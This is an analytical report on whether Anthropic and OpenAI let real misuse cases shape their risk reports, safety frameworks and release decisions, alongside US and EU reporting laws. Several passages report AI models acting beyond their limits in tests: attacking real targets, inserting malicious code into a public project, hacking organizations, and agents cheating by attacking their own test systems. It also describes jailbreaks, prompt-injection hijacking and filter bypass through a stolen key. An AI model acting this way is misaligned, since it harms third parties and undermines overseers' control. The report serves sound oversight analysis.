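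A developer must report a "critical safety incident". Three of the four kinds involve stolen model weights, loss of control, or a model that deceives its developer. Ordinary misuse by customers could qualify only under the fourth, which covers actual harm from a catastrophic risk. No published misuse case is known to have caused harm on that scale. Even a serious attempt to make a weapon would not count if it was blocked.

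| Rules | When the developer must report misuse it caught | What could prompt a reassessment |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | The misuse led to a listed serious harm; 2 to 15 days | A serious incident or near miss that materially undermines the Model Report |
| California | The misuse caused catastrophic harm; 15 days | The developer's own criteria, and a yearly review of its framework |
| New York | The same; 72 hours | The same |
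| Illinois | The same; 72 hours | A yearly outside audit from 2028 |

The requirement about human oversight fits the evidence poorly. People approved the main steps of GTG-1002's attacks, so a similar campaign might fall outside the definition even if it did $1 billion in damage. A law meant to cover dangerous hacking would work better if its definition depended on the damage and the model's contribution, regardless of who supervised the attack.

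All three laws exclude risks from information that is publicly available in a similar form. This exclusion resembles the argument that an attacker could have used another tool. But the information must be available from a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer can't use the exclusion merely because a competitor's chatbot would have given the same answer.

California's legislators deliberately narrowed the reporting duty with amendments that limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that result in harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The higher bar spares officials many trivial reports but leaves a large gap in reporting. *Designing escalation criteria* gives the example of a breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm, yet falls far below both thresholds. It points to the EU's rules for financial firms as a middle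 course, with triggers such as 100,000 affected clients or losses above €100,000. The ShinyHunters affiliates reached airline systems holding tens of millions of passenger records, so triggers of that size would probably have applied to some of their attacks.

The duty to publish a safety framework may matter more for ordinary misuse. In California and New York, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must describe how they revisit their framework, including "any criteria that trigger updates". A company could choose criteria that don't include misuse. But if it promises to reassess after a serious case of misuse, that promise becomes enforceable, because the law requires the company to follow its own framework. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets a penalty for breaking such a promise of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3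 million after that.

Both states also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it. A developer that found a working universal jailbreak for weapons questions and kept describing its safeguards as robust could be legally liable, as well as having a weak safety argument. The rule exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so a company that had honestly judged the jailbreak unimportant would have a defense.

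Illinois also requires independent auditors to examine large developers every year from 2028, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the audit report must describe whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and explain any deviations. An auditor could therefore check whether a company followed its own procedure for misuse findings, but might have no reason to object if the procedure was weak. Skadden expects the public to see a redacted copy of the report with a summary, while Crowell & Moring mentions only a "high-level summary".

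Incident reports will be even less visible. California and New York exempt them from public records laws and will publish only anonymized, aggregated information, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Many other countries have no comparable reporting duty. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 78 of 105 records on serious incident reporting documented the absence of a rule.

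### A four-step test

Since the laws leave so much to the companies, readers need their own way to judge whether a finding reached the safety argument. Four questions can be put to any published case:

1. **Did the company act on the finding?** Banning the accounts, warning victims and telling other developers all count. Nearly every published case passes, so this step does little to separate one company from another.
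2. **Did the finding change a safeguard?** The company should name the change, such as a new classifier or a tighter access rule. A general statement that it uses findings to improve its defenses is weaker evidence. The best evidence would be a test showing that the attackers' method no longer works.
3. **Did a formal risk assessment cite the finding?** A safety framework, system card, safeguards report or risk report should use the case as evidence for or against a particular claim. A sentence noting that the company has a threat intelligence team does not count.
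4. **Did the finding change a rating, a threshold or a release decision?** The company might raise its estimate of a risk, add a kind of attacker to its threat model and lower a threshold to match, or delay or restrict a model.

A company can reasonably stop after the third step. Most single cases should shift confidence only a little, and a company that explains why a case left its rating unchanged has used the evidence properly. It is more troubling when a company says nothing at the third step, because readers can't tell whether it weighed the case and dismissed it or never considered it.

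Conversely, a company may tighten a safeguard or raise a risk rating because of its own tests, shortly after its investigators publish an alarming case. The dates alone don't show that the case influenced the decision, so the fourth step requires a stated reason, in the assessment itself or in a changelog. A company may also have stated the connection in a document that only regulators see, so failing the third or fourth step means only that it has not shown a connection publicly.

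## Anthropic's risk reports and safeguards

Anthropic usually passes the first two steps of the four-step test. It bans the people it catches, and it has often built new classifiers in response. It has shown much less at the third and fourth steps. It raised two of its risk ratings in August 2026, but attributed the increases to a failure in its own safeguards and to the behavior of AI models in tests. The cases in its threat reports, which involved hackers, weapons builders and scientists, do not appear to have influenced either change.

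### The safeguard argument of February 2026

A short section of Anthropic's first *Risk Report*, called "Threat intelligence", describes outside firms that Anthropic pays to search the dark web and other hard-to-reach parts of the internet. It isn't about the investigators who track GTG groups. The firms look for universal jailbreaks on chemical and biological questions, black markets that sell jailbreaks, and leaked API keys, especially from organizations that Anthropic has exempted from its classifiers. These searches can turn up a tool for misuse before anyone uses it, but they would not find a scientist who simply asks Claude for help.

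The searches matter because Anthropic's safeguard claim for known weapons is mostly about jailbreaks. The argument runs as follows:

1. Making a biological weapon takes months, so a non-expert would probably need dozens of answers over weeks or months.
2. To get them, the person would need a universal jailbreak that leaves the quality of the answers largely intact.
3. Such jailbreaks are rarely public. Anthropic had not learned of a single one since it launched stronger classifiers in May 2025.
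4. If they became common, Anthropic would very likely notice and could take costly measures to keep the risk low.

Anthropic had earlier predicted that a jailbreak of this kind would be publicly available on one day in every five to ten, or less often. One day in five is 73 days a year, and a patient novice could save up dozens of questions to ask on one of those days. The prediction is therefore reassuring only if the novice has to keep coming back with new problems. Anthropic expects this, but it concedes that someone might get a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out alone, in which case it has less confidence in its safeguards.

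Anthropic knew of no such days in more than six months, which was better than the prediction. But its vendors had found nothing in private forums, and it couldn't tell whether nothing was there or they couldn't get in. Its bug bounty is better evidence, because more than 100 hackers a month try to break the classifiers for up to $45,000 per new universal jailbreak. They and other outside testers found some, and Anthropic admitted that fixing them had taken longer than it hoped.

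Anthropic also said it had "de-emphasized" offline monitoring, in which slower, more accurate classifiers review conversations afterward, because the results had not been useful enough to act on. The argument therefore relied mainly on blocking dangerous answers as Claude produced them, and much less on detecting the patterns that misuse investigators look for.

The chapter on known weapons names none of the misuse cases that Anthropic had published by then. The omission is partly excusable because those cases involved hacking, fraud and propaganda, and none was biological. But three months earlier, the GTG-1002 case had shown how people can split a forbidden project into harmless-looking pieces, and the report assumed that this would not work well for weapons.

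### How the assumptions compare with later cases

Anthropic listed several other ways someone might get dangerous help and explained why it thought each was unlikely. The table compares four assumptions from February with evidence that became public later that year.

| February assumption | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| Weaker models add little catastrophic risk, even with fewer protections | A researcher used two of them in weeks of work on avian influenza |
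| Attackers are unlikely to exploit a trusted customer's exemption, for example with a stolen key | Criminals trade in stolen keys, and contractors obtained one for a model running without biological classifiers |
| Questions about harmless-looking topics are unlikely to give an attacker much help | Classifiers let through most of the work on orthopoxviruses, venoms and toxins |
| Opus 4.6 could not help well-resourced groups make novel weapons | Trained scientists used Claude for dual-use research, one of them with the stronger Opus 5 |

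The first assumption depends on how Anthropic divides its models into two groups. Anthropic protects its stronger models at AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which includes the real-time classifiers. Models at ASL-2 have more basic protections, such as usage rules and training to refuse harmful requests. Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, the models the avian influenza researcher used, were both at ASL-2.

Anthropic tested Sonnet 4 in a trial where people spent two days planning how to acquire a biological weapon. Participants with only the internet scored 25% on average, those with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those with the more capable Opus 4 scored 63%. The Sonnet 4 average was 1.7 times the internet-only average, well below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 times for stronger protections. Opus 4 was also below the threshold, at about 2.5 times, but Anthropic applied the stronger protections to it anyway because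 it could no longer rule out that they were needed.

The trial is decent evidence about planning an attack with a known weapon, but it provides little evidence about helping a specialist design studies of how a virus adapts to mammals. On a separate virology test, all of Anthropic's models beat the human experts' score of 22%. The researcher's case involved a kind of help that the trial didn't measure, though it doesn't refute the claim that ASL-2 models add little catastrophic risk.

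The assumption about exemptions came into question sooner. In February Anthropic allowed one life sciences company up to 10,000 exemptions from the classifiers. A few hundred other users also had exemptions, and a government version of Claude ran on classified networks, where the classifiers were not required. Anthropic judged that an attacker was unlikely to exploit such access because it vetted trusted users and watched for leaked keys, though it called such exploitation "not implausible".

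Two months later, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labeling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that for roughly two weeks the key gave them access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the classifiers that block biological answers. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out, and nobody took model weights or customer data. The contractors were not customers with an exemption, and nothing suggests they wanted a weapon, but they got much the same access that Anthropic had thought hard to get.

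Anthropic's views on harmless-looking questions are easier to reconcile. When it said in February that the design of its classifiers limited what people could learn by asking such questions, it had novices in mind, whereas its September warning about the limits of classifiers was about experts.

The February report already covered misuse by experts in its chapter on novel weapons. Anthropic wrote that it was focused on well-resourced programs and cited credible evidence that secret ones exist. But the summary listed only "ongoing capabilities monitoring" as the current protection, although the classifiers for known weapons may have helped too. Anthropic based its rating of "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" mainly on the claim that Opus 4.6 lacked the necessary capabilities.

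The tests partly supported that claim. When PhD-level experts used the model to work out how to reconstruct a difficult virus, their protocols averaged 5.6 critical failures, above the minimum of 1.8 that Anthropic required to rule out the danger. Outside experts found that the model made research faster and broader but did not consistently produce original ideas. The biological cases fit this description, since Claude mostly saved trained people time. Anthropic would need to decide how much saved time matters to a weapons program, which none of these tests measured.

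### What raised the ratings in August

Anthropic's second *Risk Report*, published on August 14, 2026, is 186 pages long and covers events up to July 15. The most serious disclosure was that from May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biological classifiers did not block anything on the platforms where contractors rate and converse with its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

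A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers flagged, so nobody reviewed the flagged material. Outside firms had vetted the workers, and Anthropic concluded that many of these firms could not have screened out even the kind of attacker it worries about for known weapons. It conceded in a footnote that such a person could probably have been hired, for instance as a red-teamer.

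The February report described regular checks that sent identical prompts through Anthropic's own platform and those of Amazon and Google, to make sure all three blocked the same content. The checks did not cover the contractors' platforms. Anthropic now says that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

To check whether anyone had exploited the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had typed during those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had written 757 of them, and 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations might have been dual-use. The search could evidently recognize open requests for harmful biology, because it found hundreds from red-teamers. The search is weaker evidence about people who disguised their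 purpose, as the scientists in the September cases may have done.

Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short, but it retroactively raised its February rating for known weapons from "very low" to "low". It also said the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about. This finding about Anthropic's safeguards changed a published rating for a stated reason, as the fourth step requires, but the finding was a broken control and did not come from any known misuse.

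The other increase was for misalignment, the risk that AI models pursue harmful aims of their own, which Anthropic raised from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. One was a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, which gave models internet access and switched off their normal safeguards. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, says the models took unapproved action against real targets in ten of 122 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 or a rival model tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. Anthropic had disclosed shortly before that Claude models had hacked three organizations during testing, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations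 during testing*.

Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low" but that it had raised the rating because it was less certain. The Next Web adds that senior people had disagreed about the increase. Claude disclosed the disagreement in its review of the draft, and Anthropic published that review with the report.

An incident at another company also affected the argument. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) explains that Anthropic doubted severe, widespread misalignment would arise in a model that nobody had deliberately trained to misbehave. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic said it was less confident in this view. Anthropic could likewise state which of its claims are affected by a case of misuse by a hacker or a virologist, and whether the case makes it more or less confident in them.

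### Traces of real misuse in the August report

Anthropic found the chikungunya project in May 2026, well before the July cutoff, so it could have used the case in its August report. Neither The Next Web nor the security blog mentions the case in its account of the report's biological incidents. The case may still be in the report, which is very long and partly redacted, or Anthropic may have left it out to keep its investigation quiet until September. The orthopoxvirus case is different because it involved Opus 5, which Anthropic released after the cutoff. But the cutoff was not strict, since Anthropic included tests that the UK institute ran in late July.

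A finding about state-linked biologists would have been clearly relevant to the argument. The AI blogger thezvi (2026) describes in *Anthropic Risk Report* how the August report estimates the chance of a catastrophe from novel weapons. That estimate gives each well-resourced actor a 1 to 10% chance of attempting to make such a weapon, each attempt a 1 to 10% chance of success, and a successful weapon a 5 to 20% chance of deliberate or accidental use per decade. The overall chance is between one in 20,000 and one in 50 per decade, which matches those inputs if there are about ten such actors.

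Misuse investigations bear on both the number of actors and the chance that each one tries. If Anthropic raised the upper figure for attempts from 10% to 30%, for example, the highest overall estimate would triple to 6% per decade. thezvi thinks the figure for attempts is too low, especially for large countries, and notes that Anthropic believes some programs exist. The five biological cases don't show that anyone tried to make a weapon, so they may not justify a higher number. But readers could judge the estimate better if Anthropic said what its investigators had found and why it did or didn't matter.

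Real misuse supports one part of *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the change to data retention. Anthropic plans to keep customers' data for 30 days on its most capable models, including for customers who now have zero data retention. The company argues that harmful projects often consist of requests that look innocent one at a time. It also says it has seen attackers take over a customer's account or key and turn Claude against that customer's own systems, data or staff, and that it caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time.

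This comes close to meeting the third step, because Anthropic uses attacks it has seen to justify a particular safeguard in a formal risk assessment. It would meet the step more clearly if Anthropic named the cases or said how many attacks it would have missed without the stored data. The policy also partly reverses Anthropic's position in February, when it played down reviewing conversations afterward. Six months later, it wanted to store a month of conversations for that purpose.

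The chikungunya case illustrates the need for the new rule well, since the scientists' platform relied on zero retention to hide its content, but it did not prompt the change. On April 2, a month before its classifier blocked the grant application, Anthropic (2026) said on its safety policy updates page that it had finished an internal report on how different retention rules could improve its safeguards. The security blog predicts that the new rule will drive away some heavily regulated customers, because they chose zero retention to protect their own data.

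The August report gives distillation more attention than most kinds of misuse. Anthropic counts an attack as successful if someone collects about 10,000 transcripts or more and a model trained on them becomes clearly better at coding, hacking or biology. To prevent this, Anthropic summarizes Claude's reasoning before showing it to users, and has a smaller model paraphrase what Claude writes between tool uses. It tested these defenses by training models on real transcripts. With the defenses in place, the models improved less at coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic called the defenses "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

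Anthropic defined a successful attack, used that definition to test its defenses and published a disappointing result. The same approach would work for stolen keys or false claims of authorization. Anthropic has a strong commercial reason to study distillation in particular, because competitors can use it to copy Anthropic's product.

The report also cites the apparent absence of one kind of misuse as evidence. Some AI agents are exempt from the biological classifiers, and an attacker might hijack one through prompt injection, by hiding instructions in material the agent reads. Anthropic considers it extremely unlikely that anyone would get serious help with a biological weapon this way. One of its reasons is that criminals would already be hijacking agents on a large scale to get free use of AI if they could, and nobody appears to have done so.

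The hacking cases weaken this argument. Criminals can already get cheap access to Claude from resellers or with stolen keys, so they have less reason to develop a harder method. GTG-50020's campaign against AI companies was a different kind of attack, but it suggests that criminals are working on ways to trick automated systems into giving up access.

### Why hacking has no rating of its own

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the rules for the company's risk reports. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, has four thresholds, which cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. None covers hacking by people who misuse Claude. The policy addresses catastrophic risks, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and leaves other harms to Anthropic's usage policy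 and further research.

The February *Risk Report* gives part of the reasoning for putting biological weapons first. Anthropic argued that people can build defenses against hacking, possibly with AI's help, but that it is hard to see how defenses could outweigh the danger from new pathogens. Biological catastrophes are also rare and may come without warning, so society can't learn from a series of smaller ones, whereas hacking happens all the time and defenders can adapt.

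That is a reasonable basis for setting priorities, but it includes a claim that misuse investigations can test. If AI helps attackers more than defenders, the case for leaving hacking out is weaker, and Microsoft's October warning suggested that it does. Adapting to attacks also does little for a hospital or power company that is the first victim of a new one. The February report itself lists cyberattacks alongside weapons of mass destruction as "catastrophic harm categories" that the usage policy forbids.

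In August, critics again raised the omission of hacking from the core threat models. thezvi found it odd. He understood the argument that hacking isn't catastrophic enough by itself, but thought Anthropic had to deal with it in practice. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* observes that hacking drove more of the changes in the report than anything else, including the misalignment rating, the data retention rule and the defenses against distillation, yet has no chapter or rating of its own.

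Anthropic raised a risk rating partly because models had hacked real organizations on their own initiative, but no rating in the policy would have covered a criminal telling Claude to hack the same organizations. The victims' losses could be the same in both cases, although a model that attacks without instructions may be much harder to control.

The policy's rules on timing have a similar gap. Anthropic must publish an analysis between its regular reports if it releases a significantly more capable model, or runs one internally that poses significantly greater risks. It has no such duty after discovering serious misuse. Each regular report must cover noteworthy lapses in the safeguards, so the contractor gap had to appear. A report could include a misuse case as evidence of how well a safeguard works, or under "any other considerations material to our risk analysis", but Anthropic decides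 whether the case is material. Requiring every report to discuss the main misuse findings since the last one would close much of this gap.

Anthropic also made its threshold for novel weapons harder to reach. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in February, the threshold applied to models that could "significantly help" groups such as expert-backed teams. On May 26 Anthropic changed it to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise, letting a well-funded team do without one of the few hundred or so specialists it would otherwise need. Anthropic said the new wording better matched the danger it had in mind.

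The Next Web reports that Anthropic now thinks its models may give significant uplift to the relevant groups but do not meet the new threshold. A state laboratory that already employs good virologists could save months of work with Claude, even if Claude could not replace a world-leading specialist. Even many biological cases like this would not show that a model had met the threshold. thezvi agrees that the new wording describes the main danger but worries that Anthropic will ignore all others.

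### Decisions that followed cases and decisions that followed tests

The table gives the main reason for each of Anthropic's recent changes, as far as the company or those reporting on it have explained the change.

| Change | Main reason |
|---|---|
| New classifiers for weapons development and high-yield explosives | Misuse cases |
| Broader classifiers for hacking | Study of 832 banned accounts |
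| 30-day data retention on the most capable models | Attacks that Anthropic had seen, and the need to connect separate requests |
| Higher rating for known chemical and biological weapons | The contractor gap |
| Higher rating for misalignment | AI models' behavior in hacking tests |
| Restricted access to the Mythos models | Tests of hacking ability before release |
| Loss of access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June | US export controls after a warning about jailbreaks |
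| Pause on releasing new frontier models | Misuse classifiers below the standard Anthropic wanted |

Misuse cases led mostly to new or better safeguards, while the ratings and the biggest restrictions had other causes. Trusted access is partly an exception, because Anthropic used its biological misuse cases to argue for expanding it. But Anthropic had been exempting vetted users from its classifiers well before those cases. It had tightened the process in November 2025, when it began granting exemptions to individual employees of large organizations instead of everyone there and added a check on whether an organization's work could increase the overall risk of harm.

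Anthropic restricted the Mythos models because tests before release showed a marked jump in hacking ability. It published the evidence and gave access only to selected organizations through Project Glasswing, a program for securing important software. It held back a general release until it had built stronger safeguards. The public version, Fable 5, is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, but Lawfare explains that it passes questions about cybersecurity, chemistry, biology and distillation to the less capable Opus 4.8.

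Earlier hacking cases may have made Anthropic more cautious, since GTG-1002 had already shown what attackers could do with a weaker model. But the tests were enough reason to act, and they let Anthropic do so before anyone was harmed, which is rarely possible when the evidence comes from a misuse case.

Tests don't always lead to restrictions. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported on a separate assessment from February, in which Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were more susceptible to misuse when they operated a computer. In some tests they knowingly gave small amounts of help toward making chemical weapons. The assessment mainly covered what models might do of their own accord, and Anthropic still concluded that the risk was low but not negligible.

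In June 2026, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told US officials that people might be able to jailbreak Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Department then barred all foreign nationals from using the models, wherever they lived, and Anthropic cut off every customer to comply. The government had threatened export controls before. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that the White House objected when an organization with ties to the Chinese Communist Party got access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the company had revoked that access, which involved a global telecom company, without needing the threat. In both disputes, officials were worried about how the models might be misused.

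The pause on new releases is the decision most likely to have been driven by misuse. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced it in an essay on November 30. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the aim was to let safety measures keep up with development. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) gives the specific reason, which was that Anthropic had found its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

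This release decision was based on a weakness in safeguards against misuse, so it meets half of the fourth step. It doesn't meet the other half because Amodei didn't state a connection to a case. Anthropic might have found the weakness by red-teaming, by investigating real users, or by raising its standard for stronger models. The pause came about two months after the September threat report, but the timing alone doesn't show a connection.

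In the same essay, Amodei announced a separate delay, moving the first stage of training Anthropic's next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported Amodei saying that no specific incident had prompted this. He was referring to the training delay, so misuse cases could still have contributed to the pause on releases. Anthropic could settle the matter by publishing which attacks its classifiers failed to stop and whether testers or real users carried them out.

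## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and system cards

OpenAI's framework rates models for hacking ability, unlike Anthropic's policy, so a case of criminal hacking could in principle change a published OpenAI rating. In September 2026 the company released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it has placed at its highest cybersecurity level, and explained that rating with test results. Real misuse informed how OpenAI tested Astra's safeguards, but the company named no case from its threat reports when it justified the ratings.

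### What the framework tracks

OpenAI's safety framework is the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The first version dates from December 2023, and the version of April 15, 2025 appears to be the latest. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, a much higher threshold than the one in California's law.

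OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability and sets two thresholds for each.

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in making a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems by itself, or carries out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a general goal |
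| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer | Fully automates AI research |

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework classes a model as High if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and as Critical if it creates a new one. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development.

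Two internal reports support each release decision. The Capabilities Report collects the test results. The Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could occur, the protections against each, the evidence that they work, and the risk that remains. A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews both reports and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decides. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

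The Safeguards Report resembles a safety case. In it, OpenAI can argue that malicious users cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will catch them before they do unacceptable harm, or that the people with access won't misuse it. Misuse investigations are most relevant to the monitoring argument, because they record how long an attacker was active and what the attacker did in that time.

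The biology threshold compares a model with the tools available in 2021, so OpenAI can't avoid a High rating by pointing out that a rival's chatbot would have helped just as much. However, if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the competitor.

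### Where real misuse could prompt a review

OpenAI promises in the framework that if it finds "reasonable evidence that our safeguards are not working as expected", it will check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. If a hacker used ChatGPT for months before being banned, that would seem to count as such evidence. OpenAI also says it will review its list of tracked risks when it learns significant new information.

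An appendix suggests evidence that a Safeguards Report might contain, including field data such as how common jailbreaks were in earlier deployments, how quickly the monitoring teams acted, and how long OpenAI took to fix a new jailbreak. These are only suggestions, and OpenAI does not commit to considering its threat reports. In a footnote, it calls past deployments an important source of information about existing risks, but adds that some safeguards must guard against harms that have never happened. That is a good reason to rely on tests of safeguards against pandemics, but a weaker one for hacking, where there is plenty of experience to learn from.

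OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, added in May 2026 to meet California's law and the EU code, is more explicit. It lists "post-deployment threat intelligence monitoring" among the ways OpenAI decides whether a model needs more protection, and gives a serious incident as an example of something that could lead OpenAI to update a Model Report. Unlike the EU code, it does not mention near misses, so it is less clear that catching a dangerous user before any damage would lead to an update.

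This second framework also has three tiers for hacking, and the upper two closely match High and Critical. The examples for the lowest tier include campaigns against several organizations and advice that helps attackers stay hidden for longer. Threat investigators see this kind of activity. If they found someone using ChatGPT to automate an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended company, they would have direct evidence that the model belonged in the middle tier. OpenAI could use the tiers to connect its threat reports with its ratings, but it doesn't describe doing so.

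### How the ratings rose

In April 2025 OpenAI still relied on an inability claim. It wrote that its evaluations showed that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The table shows how that changed.

| Date | Decision | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Prepare stronger safeguards as models approach High in biology | Expected capabilities |
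| February 2026 | First release of a model treated as High in cybersecurity | Probably precaution |
| August 7, 2026 | Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity | Tests, expert assessments and precaution |
| September 1, 2026 | Astra is Critical in cybersecurity | Tests and expert assessments |
| September 3, 2026 | Treat Astra as High in biology | Tests and precaution |
| September 22, 2026 | Treat GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna as High in both | Tests, and comparison with earlier models |

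OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cites the June 2025 decision as a precedent for the company's handling of Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the February date but no reason for the rating. Precaution is a fair guess, because OpenAI wrote in its governance framework that it had treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. A High rating can therefore mean that OpenAI is unsure whether a model crosses the threshold, and it never means that a user has received dangerous help.

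The biology rating in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) combines tests with precaution. OpenAI used four tests of practical laboratory knowledge that a novice would lack, and based the threshold for each on experts' scores. Astra refused some questions, so OpenAI also calculated an upper bound on its score by counting every refusal as correct.

| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Upper bound |
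|---|---|---|---|
| Virology experiments that went wrong | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Knowledge that specialists rarely write down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four, but the third only because of the refusals. OpenAI thinks two of the tests may have become too easy to be useful, and says laboratory studies with people could still change its conclusion. On four newer or retained tests of the skills an expert would need to design a novel threat, Astra stayed below every provisional threshold, so OpenAI did not rate it Critical in biology.

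The cybersecurity evidence is stronger. OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to find and exploit unknown flaws. Human experts supervised the work for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra could run its own code outside the browser's protective sandbox in a version that lacked some of the usual defenses. Doing the same in the official release took another 12 hours. Astra also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

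Irregular, an outside security lab, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the lab's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but it never succeeded against a fully hardened target. This could have supported a lower rating, because the Critical threshold is about hardened targets. OpenAI was right to give more weight to its own experts' successes, since failing Irregular's test doesn't disprove an ability demonstrated in another.

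The Critical rating also exposed a gap in the framework. OpenAI had committed to halting development of a Critical model until it specified adequate safeguards, and had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, and described the protections it added. But without an updated framework, outsiders can't compare those protections with a standard OpenAI set in advance.

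In July, OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face, and the incident clearly influenced how the company handled Astra. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and tightened the isolation of its test systems. It then turned the incident into a new test, in which models attempted extremely difficult hacking tasks and could cheat by attacking the systems around them. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack of this kind in 55.4% of attempts at its highest effort setting, while Astra never did.

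Within about two months, OpenAI had turned an incident into a test and published the result in a system card. It could do the same with misuse. For example, it could base a test on the Russian-speaking malware developer who asked ChatGPT for harmless-looking pieces of code, to see whether Astra's safeguards recognize a malicious project divided in this way.

### What investigators contributed to the tests

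OpenAI easily passes the first of the four steps because it bans the people it catches, warns others and tells other companies. The system card offers better evidence for the second step than the threat reports, which make general statements about refining defenses.

Astra's misuse monitor works in two stages. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology or hacking, then a slower reasoning model checks the answers against OpenAI's rules and blocks the dangerous ones. OpenAI tested the monitor on borderline cases from real traffic, invented examples, and conversations that its technical investigations team wanted the system to catch, so the team's findings help determine whether the monitor passes.

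This also comes close to the third step, because OpenAI uses real misuse as evidence about a particular safeguard. But OpenAI doesn't identify the cases or report the monitor's score on them separately. Investigators can also only supply conversations they have already found, so a monitor could recognize all of those and still miss attackers who behave differently.

Other parts of the card match the published cases but don't refer to them. OpenAI assumes that attackers will spread steps that look permissible over several sessions and accounts, and that some will take over a trusted user's identity. The card mentions OpenAI's threat intelligence program once in the discussion of safeguards, as one of the teams that protect the company's own systems and data, which doesn't satisfy the third step.

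Astra's card also does not meet the fourth step, since OpenAI supports the card's ratings with tests and expert judgment. The card publicly summarizes a longer Safeguards Report and omits details that could help attackers. Misuse cases may have influenced the internal report, but readers cannot check.

### The evidence for the cyber safeguards

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful hacking requests and reports that it refused 91.5% of a set of jailbreak attempts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison favors Astra because OpenAI designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. Astra's own score is more credible, since half of the prompts came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had not used in training. But a persistent attacker would try more than one prompt. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of working, ten attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one success.

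The misuse monitor is meant to catch what the model lets through, and OpenAI also tested the two together. Four private red-teaming organizations found no broad jailbreak that left Astra's hacking ability intact. But OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company says it has added mitigations.

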